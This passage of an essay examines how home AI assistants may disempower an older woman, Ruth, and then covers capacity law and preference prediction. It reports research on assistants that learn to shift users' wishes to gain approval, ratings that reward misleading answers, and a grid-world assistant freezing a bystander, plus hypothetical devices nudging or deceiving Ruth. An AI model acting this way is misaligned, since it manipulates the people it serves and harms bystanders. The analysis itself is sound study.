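The result also depends on how Ruth uses the panel. If all the buttons work but she always presses 20, the formula gives 0, although nothing stops her from choosing 18. The original definition, from 2005, avoids this by taking the highest value that any pattern of presses could produce, which is 2 bits here. Yang and colleagues leave out that step and call their version "effective empowerment". Neither version measures whether the options are any good, so four buttons for 35, 36, 37 and 38 degrees would also give Ruth 2 bits.

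### Small decisions, defaults and skills

Suppose Ruth lets the device answer routine messages. She once turned down a lunch because she had a medical appointment the next morning, so the device now declines every invitation for the day before a medical appointment. Each refusal is reasonable, and Ruth might have made it herself. But after a year she has seen her friend four times instead of twelve, though she never decided to see her less often.

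Ruth could correct the device, but Brey expects people to find this uncomfortable when it is supposed to understand them well. London, Razin and colleagues add that people can lose their sense of agency when an assistant acts without waiting for instructions (*Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*). If the assistant is unobtrusive, people may also forget it is there, so Ruth might not know about its refusals and couldn't object to them.

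Defaults can make people less likely to use an option without removing it. In one scenario in Brey's essay, a refrigerator works out what a family needs, compares prices at five supermarkets and orders from the cheapest. With a refrigerator like this, Ruth could still walk to the greengrocer, but she would have little reason to go because the food would already be in the house. If she liked the walk and the conversation, she would lose both because the default is based only on price.

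Shared homes need defaults too. Brey notes that a heating system with several users has to assume some value or calculate a compromise. If Ruth likes 22 degrees and her visiting daughter Anna likes 18, a system that averages their preferences sets the temperature to 20, which neither of them chose. Ruth also has less influence than when Anna is away, because asking for one more degree raises the temperature by only half a degree.

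Businesses also have reasons to influence defaults. Brey expected smart objects to emphasise needs that a product could meet and play down the rest. He imagined a bathroom mirror that tells a man he looks tired and offers him a holiday in Hawaii at a special price if he accepts within ten minutes. If Ruth says she is lonely, a device designed this way might suggest a paid video-calling service before it mentions the free lunch club down the road.

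Skills can also fade when a device takes over a task. Ruth used to sort her tablets into a weekly box and knew what each one was for. After a year with an automatic dispenser, she might not notice if the pharmacy sent the wrong ones. London and colleagues warn that delegation can weaken people's attention, engagement and skills, though they cite earlier work for this and didn't test it themselves.

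Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They argue that losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on those values. By this test, it doesn't matter much if Ruth forgets her friend's phone number, but it is more serious if she forgets what her tablets do, because she needs to know this to check the dispenser and discuss her treatment with a doctor.

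People with failing memories have particular reason to want a device that acts without being asked. London and colleagues observe that to use an ordinary assistant well, people with failing memories have to anticipate what they will forget and set reminders for it, which takes the same abilities that are declining. But the more they rely on the device, the more harm it does when it fails. They may also find it hard to relearn a task after a year without practice. For Ruth, a device that checks the box after she fills it might therefore be better than one that fills it for her.

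### Wishes shaped by the device

The device may also change what Ruth wants, even if no one intends it to. London and colleagues worry that people will adjust their goals to what an assistant can do. If the device can order from the supermarket but not from the Saturday market, Ruth may gradually stop thinking of the market as somewhere she shops.

A device that learns from a person's reactions may have an incentive to change that person. Carroll and colleagues show how this happens when developers train a system to collect as much approval as possible over time, and the person rates each moment by how they feel at the time. In their example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy material. He hates the first item, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later item at +100. The first two scores cancel out, so from the third item onwards the system scores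 higher by changing Bob than by leaving him alone.

Ruth's device could have a similar incentive if its maker trained it on how satisfied she is with each day. Outings sometimes go wrong and get low ratings, while days in front of the television reliably get decent ones. The device would score better if Ruth lost interest in going out, and it could encourage this by mentioning the rain and the long wait for the bus. She might end up truly satisfied, in which case her later ratings wouldn't reveal the problem.

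Planning further ahead can strengthen a system's incentive to change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the person's wants can change once, permanently. If the average approval available after the change is higher than anything available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always do best by causing the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably remove the incentive, because some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

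Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals that developers could give such a system and found a weakness in each:

| What the device tries to maximise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Ruth's approval at each moment, as she feels then | It gains by making her easier to please. |
| Her verdict at the end on everything that happened | It can ignore her earlier objections if she comes round. |
| Approval by the standards she had at the start | It may hold her to wishes she has outgrown. |
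| Approval by the standards she would have developed if the device had done nothing | It can't help her develop better ones, and may still influence her. |
| Her approval at each moment, without altering how her wishes develop | It may be able to do almost nothing. |
| Her approval of the very next step only | It may still use tricks that work at once, and it can't plan. |
| Approval by one set of standards that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the standards. |
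| Results that every version of her would find at least as good as if the device had done nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies. |

The last goal, which the researchers proposed themselves, is the most cautious. It allows influence that every possible version of Ruth would welcome, such as helping her learn to use a new hearing aid. It would rule out encouraging her to go out more if even one of those versions would rather have stayed at home. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

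These are theoretical results, and experiments have found only modest changes so far. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), about 980 people used an AI every day for a month. The percentage who would rather discuss personal matters with a human than an AI fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people assigned to personal conversations, it fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, a significantly larger drop than among those assigned to non-personal topics. This suggests the kind of conversation caused some of the change. It doesn't show that the change was bad for them, since some may have found the AI more useful than they expected.

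A device may gain influence over a person by agreeing with them. In an experiment with 1,000 people, *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) found that participants considered assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching their personalities had little or no such effect. If a device learned to echo Ruth's political views, she might therefore be more willing to accept its views on the memory clinic. However, people may consider an assistant persuasive even if it hasn't changed their minds.

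### What people hand over in conversation

The largest study of people handing their judgement to an AI covers chat assistants rather than home devices. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. Other software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers didn't have to read individual users' messages.

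The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This is different from low empowerment in the mathematical sense. If the device always sets the heating to 20 degrees, Ruth has 0 bits of influence over it, but she isn't disempowered in the researchers' sense if she knows this and it suits her. She could also have complete control of her calendar and still be disempowered if the device had misled her about what the clinic does.

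A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. The severe cases were rare:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases | A typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | The assistant confirms that someone is the target of a conspiracy. |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | It declares a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave. |
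| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | It writes personal messages that the user seems to send unchanged. |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software. People presumably talk to home assistants more about relationships, lifestyle and health than about software. The potential also rose with the user's vulnerability. Users were severely vulnerable in about 1 in 300 conversations.

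About 0.048% of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. Another 0.018% contained signs that a user had acted against their own values, often by sending a partner or relative a message the assistant had drafted. Some of these users later wrote, "it wasn't me". The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers could detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation.

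In most cases the users had asked for what they got. Anthropic's own summary of the study describes people as voluntarily ceding their judgement while Claude goes along. Ruth might do this by asking the device to write an apology to her friend after a quarrel. This saves her a difficult half-hour if the message expresses what she means, but if it apologises for things she doesn't regret, she may end up in a friendship on terms she never agreed to. Sharma and colleagues point out that such effects can compound, because each action changes the situation in which the person makes the next choice.

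In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to those with moderate or severe potential. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. A maker that trains a device on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading people, which is the problem Carroll and colleagues describe.

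The researchers looked for this effect in a preference model, which scores a language model's answers during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing answers this way didn't make disempowering ones much more or much less common.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine why. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

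The study is also limited to one company's product, and its lead researcher worked for that company. The automated ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone's judgement or habits changed over months. And a chat assistant has to wait for the user to send a message it has drafted, whereas a home device may be able to send the message itself.

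### When someone else loses control

A device can also give Ruth more control by taking it from other people. Suppose the residents of her building share a laundry room, and her device reserves every Saturday slot in case she wants one. Ruth has more choice, but her neighbour, who works all week, can no longer do his washing. A device that takes only Ruth's wishes into account will ignore its effects on bystanders like him.

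Yang and colleagues studied this problem in a grid world, a simple simulation in which characters move between squares. Each five-by-five grid contained walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching a goal square, and the goal then reappeared elsewhere. The assistant could help the user by moving boxes out of the way.

To test whether the trained assistant harmed the bystander, the researchers compared it with one that acted at random in the same grid. With each assistant, they estimated the bystander's empowerment at every step and added up the estimates, giving later steps slightly less weight. The trained assistant had disempowered the bystander if its total was lower than the random assistant's.

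They also proved a theorem about when this happens. Some of an assistant's actions increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. If the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant, and the bystander loses more through them than they gain from everything else the assistant does differently, the bystander is disempowered. This is almost true by definition, since it says that someone whose losses exceed their gains is worse off. It is useful because it draws attention to what the assistant does. A cramped grid may offer many chances to help the user at the bystander's expense, but the assistant still has to take them.

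The researchers trained assistants with two different aims. One maximised the user's empowerment and didn't need to know the user's goal. The other tried to get the user to the goal. The paper calls this second aim "goal inference", although its appendix says that the assistant was given the goal. Each kind of assistant worked in 100 grids at each of four levels of ability:

| What the assistant could do | Grids with a disempowered bystander: empowerment maximisation | Grids with a disempowered bystander: goal inference |
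|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The results for the two aims differed significantly only in the last two rows, where the assistant was most capable. Both kinds of assistant worked in the same grids within each row, so the difference must come from their training aims. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant froze the bystander to keep them out of the user's way. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for the interference and had less reason to prevent it.

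Bystanders lost influence in several ways. In one grid, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it arranged boxes to leave a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that corner. A household device could similarly fail to tell Ruth's neighbour that Ruth had finished with the laundry room early.

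The researchers also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 new grids, in 106 of which an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 grids and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The researchers chose to count both people equally, and they acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to favour. In the laundry room, someone would have to decide how much weight to give the neighbour's Saturday relative to Ruth's.

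A grid world can show that an assistant may harm a bystander without anyone intending it, and that the assistant's aim can matter more than its surroundings. It can't show how often such harm would happen in homes. The percentages depend on the design of the grids, and the researchers generated the main set so that the user could start out boxed in. They also depend on comparing the assistant with one that moves boxes at random, rather than with no assistant. The estimates covered only the next three steps and assumed that everyone, including the assistant, would move at random during them, so they mostly reflect where the assistant had left people and boxes. The simulated bystander also never learned or complained, whereas Ruth's neighbour would probably complain to her.

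### Should a device maximise its user's empowerment?

Several research groups have proposed empowerment as the aim of an assistant. This is attractive when the device doesn't know what the person wants, because it can keep many outcomes within her reach without guessing which one she prefers. It could clear a hallway for Ruth without knowing where she is going. It would also have a reason to avoid always setting the heating to 20 degrees, whatever she pressed.

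But more options are not always better. If Ruth can spend Thursday in any of four ways, she has 2 bits of influence over the day until she commits to one of them. A device that maximised her empowerment might put off confirming lunch with her friend, since a firm plan is hard to change. Ruth wants to have lunch, and keeping the other three options open is worth little to her. Many things people value, such as friendships and promises, involve giving up options.

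People may also choose to hand decisions over. Suppose Ruth is tired of planning meals and tells the device to choose her dinners. If her influence over dinner is measured only by what she does, it falls to zero, and a device that maximised her influence would keep handing the choice back to her. It would burden her with questions and override her decision for her own good. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone else is not disempowering in itself, and that adults sometimes give up authority voluntarily. They also think that safety should come before empowerment when someone is in acute crisis.

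A defender of empowerment can reply that Ruth may let the device choose her dinners as long as she can take the choice back. The original definition supports this, because it counts what she could do, whether or not she does it. If she can choose any of four dinners whenever she likes, her empowerment is still 2 bits even if she leaves every choice to the device. The device would have no reason to press her to choose, but it would have a reason to preserve her ability to choose. This answers the objection about dinners but not the one about lunch, since Ruth can't keep every option open and also keep a promise.

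A cancel button lets Ruth take a decision back only if she knows the device is making that decision and can use the button without Anna's password. Brey cites a proposal that smart objects should always have a manual override, which would help with the password problem. But an override is little use if she can no longer do the task herself, or if the device has changed her wishes so much that she would never think of using it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could check in with people from time to time. Ruth might get a message every few months listing what the device now decides for her and asking whether she wants any of it back.

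Some people want to make a decision they can't take back, like Ruth's instruction last spring never to let her skip the memory clinic. The instruction doesn't protect her if she can cancel it the moment she dreads going, but if she can never cancel it, her decision from last spring overrides whatever she wants now. One compromise would be to let her cancel it after a delay, perhaps two days, so that she can act on a lasting change of mind but not on one bad evening. This assumes that on the second day she still understands what she is cancelling and why she once wanted to prevent herself from doing so.

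## Who decides when the person's ability to decide is impaired?

Suppose Ruth told the device on Monday that she wanted to go to the memory clinic on Thursday, and had it book a taxi. On Tuesday evening she tells it to cancel the clinic visit. This time it is clear which appointment she means, but she has asked three times since supper what day it is. The device is unsure whether Ruth can still make this decision, which is a different question from whether her decision is a good one.

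### Suspecting that someone can't decide

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity to make a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. The impairment can be temporary. On Tuesday evening Ruth might be unable to weigh a change to her pension but able to decide about the clinic, and by the next morning she might be able to decide about both.

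Ruth only has to understand an explanation that suits her, perhaps in a few simple words, and forgetting it soon afterwards doesn't by itself mean she lacked capacity. The relevant information includes what is likely to happen if she goes, if she cancels, and if she makes no decision. Nobody may conclude that she lacks capacity merely from her age or from behaviour that invites unjustified assumptions.

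The Act's opening principles also require other people to assume that she has capacity unless someone establishes that she doesn't, and to take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. They can't conclude that she lacks capacity merely because she makes an unwise decision.

The device's evidence of impairment falls well short of this standard. Someone who has lost track of the date may still know what a memory clinic is for and why she dreads it. Her change of mind since Monday also proves little, because healthy people in the kidney study often changed their answers to the same question.

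Even a fairly accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms if Ruth could usually decide. Suppose she is unable to decide about appointments on one evening in twenty. The device detects nine in ten of those evenings, but it also raises an alarm on one in ten of the others. When it raises an alarm, the probability that she lacks capacity is 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%. In legal proceedings, that probability would have to be above 50%. A better detector might pass that threshold, but someone would still have to try to help her decide before concluding that she couldn't.

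The Act also assumes that a person makes the judgement. It protects people from liability for acts connected with someone's care, as if the person cared for had consented, but only if they have taken reasonable steps to establish whether that person lacks capacity. They must also reasonably believe that the person lacks capacity and that the act is in the person's best interests. Anna could meet these conditions by talking to her mother, but probably not just by reading an alert on her phone. The device can't meet them because it has no legal personality.

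The device can still use its suspicion to decide how to ask. It could explain the visit to Ruth before asking, and offer to go over it again in the morning. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021), a paper on robots for dementia care, describes "sundowning", an increase in confusion and agitation that many people with dementia experience late in the day. Tuesday evening may just be a bad time for Ruth to decide. But if she has capacity, delaying the cancellation even for one night overrides a decision she was entitled to make. The device should therefore tell her that it is waiting, and cancel if she insists, unless someone has good grounds to think she can't decide.

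### What each standard would tell the device

Suppose Anna comes round, talks to her mother and reasonably concludes that Ruth can't weigh the decision this evening. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, the principles behind many Western laws rank the standards for deciding on a patient's behalf. The decision-maker first follows any advance directive. Without one, they try to choose as the patient would have chosen, and if too little is known about the patient's wishes, they choose whatever is best for the patient.

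An advance directive is a statement someone makes, while they have capacity, about their care if they lose it. Ruth's instruction last spring never to let her skip the clinic looks like one. In English law, though, an advance decision is binding only if it refuses medical treatment, so hers couldn't oblige anyone to take her to an appointment. It would still be evidence of what she wants, especially if she had put it in writing. The device could keep the instruction with its date and show it to whoever has to decide. Most people never make a directive, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that directives often don't fit the situation that arises.

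Ruth could also have appointed a proxy. An ordinary power of attorney in England lapses when the person who gave it loses capacity, so people who want help after that need a lasting power of attorney. One that covers health and welfare takes effect only for decisions the person can't make. If Ruth has appointed Anna this way, the device should follow Anna's decision about the clinic this evening, but go back to following Ruth's if she can decide in the morning. To respect this arrangement, the device would have to record which decisions the power of attorney covers and treat Anna's instructions differently depending on whether Ruth can decide for herself.

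Substituted judgement means deciding as the person would have decided if able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the person would have chosen in these circumstances with their capacity intact from the moral claim that others should make that choice. The factual question differs from the one a device usually tries to answer. A device that predicts Ruth's next words would predict another refusal at nine o'clock. But substituted judgement depends on what she would choose then if she could weigh the visit properly, and Monday's conversation may be better evidence of that than Tuesday's.

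The English Act instead requires anyone deciding for Ruth, including an attorney, to act in her best interests, which means deciding what is good for her, all things considered. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, her beliefs and values, and whether she is likely to regain capacity. They must also involve her as far as practicable, and consult people she has named and people who care for her. They therefore consider much of what they would under substituted judgement, but they weigh Ruth's wishes with other factors rather than treating them as decisive.

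On Tuesday evening, this standard probably favours leaving the booking alone, because Ruth may be able to decide on Wednesday. If she still can't, Anna might reasonably keep the appointment, but that wouldn't entitle her to force Ruth into the taxi. The Act protects someone who restrains a person only if they reasonably believe the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and only if it is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. For a device, locking the front door until the taxi came would be far more serious than keeping the appointment.

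Supported decision-making means helping Ruth to make her own decision instead of making it for her. She might want her friend with her while she thinks about it, or find it easier to answer one short question at a time. The English Act requires this kind of help before anyone decides for her. Some people think the law should provide only for this help and should not let anyone else decide for her.

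### Is it ever right to decide for someone else?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities guarantees disabled people equal recognition before the law. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the treaty, interpreted this article in *General comment No. 1* (2014). The comment distinguishes mental capacity (a person's decision-making skills) from legal capacity (their standing to hold and exercise rights). Everyone has the same legal standing, even though their skills vary. The committee therefore rejects any rule under which a person loses the right to decide because they can't weigh information. It argues that tests of this ability discriminate against disabled people and assume that someone can assess the inner workings of another person's mind.

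The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities tells states to abolish substitute decision-making, and doesn't accept offering support alongside it as enough. The 2014 text defined substitute decision-making as a system that removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision; lets someone else appoint a decision-maker, possibly against the person's will; and bases decisions on the person's objective best interests. The committee later corrected the "and" to "or", so a system now counts if it has any one of these features. England's Act is hard to reconcile with the committee's position.

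If considerable effort still doesn't reveal what a person wants, the committee would have others follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. It would also have the person decide when an advance directive takes effect, but the trigger must not be an assessment of their mental capacity. Ruth could therefore write that if she asks the date three times in one evening, the device should leave medical appointments alone until morning. Her directive would give the device the authority to wait, and the device would only have to count her questions, not assess her capacity.

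Some people don't accept that support can entirely replace substitute decisions. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, they declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. The usual example is someone in a coma, who needs others to decide. Critics add that whoever interprets a silent person's will exercises power over them, and that calling this support may make it harder to challenge. A defender of the committee can answer that the standard still matters because an interpreter has to justify a decision by what Ruth cares about, while a relative who appeals to her best interests can more easily rely on their own preferences.

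For someone in a coma, the two sides may not differ much in practice, since the person's past wishes and values also count under English law. They differ much more about Ruth, who is awake and refusing. Under the English Act, Anna could consider the refusal and still keep the appointment. The committee insists on a right to take risks and make mistakes, which favours cancelling once Ruth has had whatever help she will accept. But Ruth also expressed her will on Monday and last spring, and the committee's standard provides no way to rank those wishes against Tuesday's.

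The committee also wants protection against undue influence, which includes deception and manipulation. A device that kept asking until Ruth gave in, or pretended it had lost the clinic's number, would be deciding for her while appearing to support her.

### The earlier Ruth and the present one

The best-known argument about conflicting wishes over time concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student visited regularly. She enjoyed her painting class and peanut butter sandwiches, and he thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asked what others should do if, before developing dementia, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she might have afterward.

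Dworkin argued that respect for Margo's autonomy favours following the document. He distinguished experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, such as being a good parent or remaining independent, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own standards. In his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around what they judge important. Someone with advanced dementia can no longer make such judgements, so he thought respecting their autonomy meant respecting the judgements they made earlier. He also held that people still have critical interests when they can no longer think about them, much as they can have an interest in whether others keep a promise to them after they have forgotten it. Dworkin accepted that there might be other reasons to keep a happy person alive, but he denied that respect for her autonomy was one of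 them.

Rebecca Dresser, a lawyer and bioethicist, replied in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995) that she doubted most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about the shape of their life as a whole, since many take life a day at a time. A healthy person who signs such a document also knows little about what dementia will be like for them. People normally revise their plans as they learn more, but Margo can't. Dresser thought policy should give priority to the interests of the person who is there now, and Margo plainly enjoys her days. She also raised the possibility that dementia changes people so much that the earlier person has no special claim to control what happens to the later one.

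The central disagreement is whether Margo still has an interest in something she can no longer care about. If she does, treating her harms her in a way she will never notice. If she doesn't, following the document sacrifices her for someone who no longer exists in any sense that matters to her. In "Respecting the Margins of Agency" (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska proposed a middle position. She argued that many people with dementia can still value things even when they can't work out how to act on their values, and that others should then help them act on the values they have now.

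Ruth's case is much less serious, and if she has capacity on Tuesday, her present decision stands on any of these views. If she doesn't, Dworkin's argument favours the clinic visit, because her spring instruction came from a considered wish to go on living in her own house. Dresser's argument would give more weight to how much the visit would distress her now. On Jaworska's view, the reason Ruth gives when asked would matter. "I'm frightened" and "I'd rather not spend the time I have left on tests" call for different responses, since the second may express a value she still holds.

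A device can favor Ruth's earlier or current wishes without anyone intending it to. If its maker trained it on ten years of her messages from before her memory declined, it would tend to treat her new wishes as mistakes. This looks like Dworkin's view, but his argument covers only what she thought important about her life. The device would also preserve habits, such as ordering a strong coffee that she no longer likes. A device that adapts quickly would favor her current wishes instead. Suppose the weight it gives to each statement halves every month. After six months, Ruth's spring instruction counts for 1/64 as much as something she said today. If the weight halves every five years, the instruction still counts for about 93% as much. An engineer who picks one of these settings to improve predictions is also choosing how much Ruth's earlier wishes count.

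Kubota and colleagues point out that most methods for learning preferences assume that a person's preferences and abilities stay constant, which suits dementia badly. Wishes can change in people without dementia too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. Instead of assuming that Ruth's preferences stay constant, the device could store her considered statements, dated, separately from her habits. Whoever has to decide could then see that her wishes conflict, which a single averaged prediction would hide.

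### How well relatives predict

Substituted judgement works only if someone can tell what the person would have chosen. The standard evidence on this is a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review combined 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, 151 hypothetical scenarios and 19,526 paired responses. Patients said which treatments they would want if they couldn't decide for themselves, and their proxies independently predicted the answers.

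The proxies were right 68% of the time. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* also reports that proxies chosen by patients were no more accurate than those assigned by law, and that discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't significantly improve accuracy. Other evidence on discussion is mixed. One study covered in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found that proxies were more accurate after earlier discussions. That paper reports a median accuracy of 71% in scenarios involving cognitive impairment.

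A figure such as 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how easy the questions were. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 proxies predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% were right. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a proxy who knew nothing about the patient and always guessed "yes" would have done slightly better. The researchers also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

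$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.96 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if proxies gave the same share of "yes" answers at random.

More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review concerned life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Anna has probably heard her mother talk about the memory clinic far more often than about ventilators, so she may predict better here. But if someone asks her what Ruth would want, she may answer with what she thinks is good for Ruth. *Prediction of life-story narrative* cites a study, mainly of white, educated American women, in which 78% of proxies focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

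### Could a device predict better?

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient wants. Critics objected that this would treat Ruth based on what other women of 79 want rather than on her own reasons.

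Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a personalised version, the P4, which would be a language model trained further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and interviews. The proposal drew many objections, which they answered in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). They hadn't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

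Some critics doubt that a language model can predict what a patient would want. Its answer may change with the wording of the question, or it may default to the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider these technical problems that experiments will have to settle, and note that wording influences people too. Others object that a model can't understand a patient's reasons. The reply is that it could still point to them, for instance by finding an old email in which a man wrote, after someone's stroke, that he would never want to live like that. A model may also give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its prediction, but people can read the email for themselves.

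*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) objects that a predictor is unnecessary if a patient's records contain relevant evidence of what they want, and unhelpful if they don't. This is persuasive when the evidence is one clear email, which the family should simply read, but weaker when it consists of hundreds of small hints that no relative has time to put together. Researchers can test whether a model can combine such hints accurately.

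The data can also mislead. People present themselves selectively on social media, though Earp and colleagues reply that they may do the same in a formal conversation about their care. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often say less about the preferences of marginalised patients. It says that models based on a patient's own data should do much better. But a patient who rarely saw a doctor or wrote emails would leave such a model little to learn from.

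In tests so far, machines have predicted people's wishes about as well as human proxies, or slightly better. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, by a team that includes two of the P4's critics, compared a model that used demographic data with one that used the kind of data found in health records and one that used richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted whether people would want resuscitation better than their partners did, but the best accuracy was 70.6%.

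In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients created from the answers of real people who had had cancer. Each question offered two treatments that differed in features such as expected survival and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's answers, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. With only five answers to learn from, its accuracy was 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a later poster, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, the same researchers describe the earlier data as homogeneous and say it is unclear whether models can predict individual choices when people's preferences differ. This is a serious gap because a predictor that relies mostly on common preferences could do the most harm to people with unusual wishes.

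None of these tests can show whether a prediction was right for someone who had lost capacity. Nobody can ask that person what they would have chosen, and if they recover, the illness may have changed their view. Earp and colleagues accept this, but point out that the same problem applies equally to predictions by relatives.

### An agent for advance care planning

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, December 2025) reports on a prototype agent that people could instruct in advance. The 15 participants in Singapore were aged 41 to 68, and most had experienced a life-limiting illness themselves or through someone close to them. Six couldn't name anyone they trusted to act as their proxy. Each participant told the agent what mattered to them, then considered five situations in which their heart might stop, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They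 chose whether they wanted resuscitation before seeing the agent's recommendation and its reasons. The agent used GPT-4o with the participant's latest answers in its prompt, so "training" it meant changing those answers.

Participants agreed with the agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). The agent's accuracy as a predictor was lower, at 74.7%, because its recommendation matched the choice participants had already made in only 56 cases. In the other nine cases where they agreed, the agent recommended the opposite of their original choice, and they accepted it after reading the reasons. A rule that recommended the most common choice in each situation to everyone would have matched 53 cases. That rule benefits from hindsight, but the small difference suggests that the agent's knowledge of each person added little.

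In the nine reversals, the agent's explanation may have reminded people of what they cared about, or it may have talked them out of what they wanted. One participant implied the first when she said it gave her words for feelings she couldn't express. Another complained that the agent was too agreeable and should have challenged him more. If a fluent explanation can change the mind of a healthy 50-year-old, it might change Ruth's more easily on a bad evening, and her agreement would then be poor evidence that the device had understood her.

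Participants had different ideas about what such an agent should do, and some moved between them. Sim and colleagues grouped these ideas into four roles but did not report how many people favoured each. In two, the agent would only advise, either by drawing out a person's values or by letting them rehearse hard situations. In the other two, it would act as a proxy, either with legal authority of its own or with a human signing off each decision. One woman said she would trust the agent over her doctor, and thought it might sometimes be better than relatives who wanted her to live whatever happened. A man who had agreed with most of its recommendations still thought that because the choice was so painful, "the bot cannot make it".

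The researchers themselves favour a role in between, as an advocate that represents the person's wishes to family and doctors without making the decision. They leave open whether it should only repeat what the person said or also argue for it and adapt over time. Even repetition could have helped one participant, whose mother had wanted a quiet death. In the panic of her last hours, he told the doctor something else. An advocate that argues and adapts is riskier, because it might end up arguing for something the person never said.

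Another participant doubted that resuscitation would work but chose it in most situations because she wanted her children to know that they had tried. An agent that considered only her comfort and survival would have missed this reason.

### Prediction as evidence and prediction as decision

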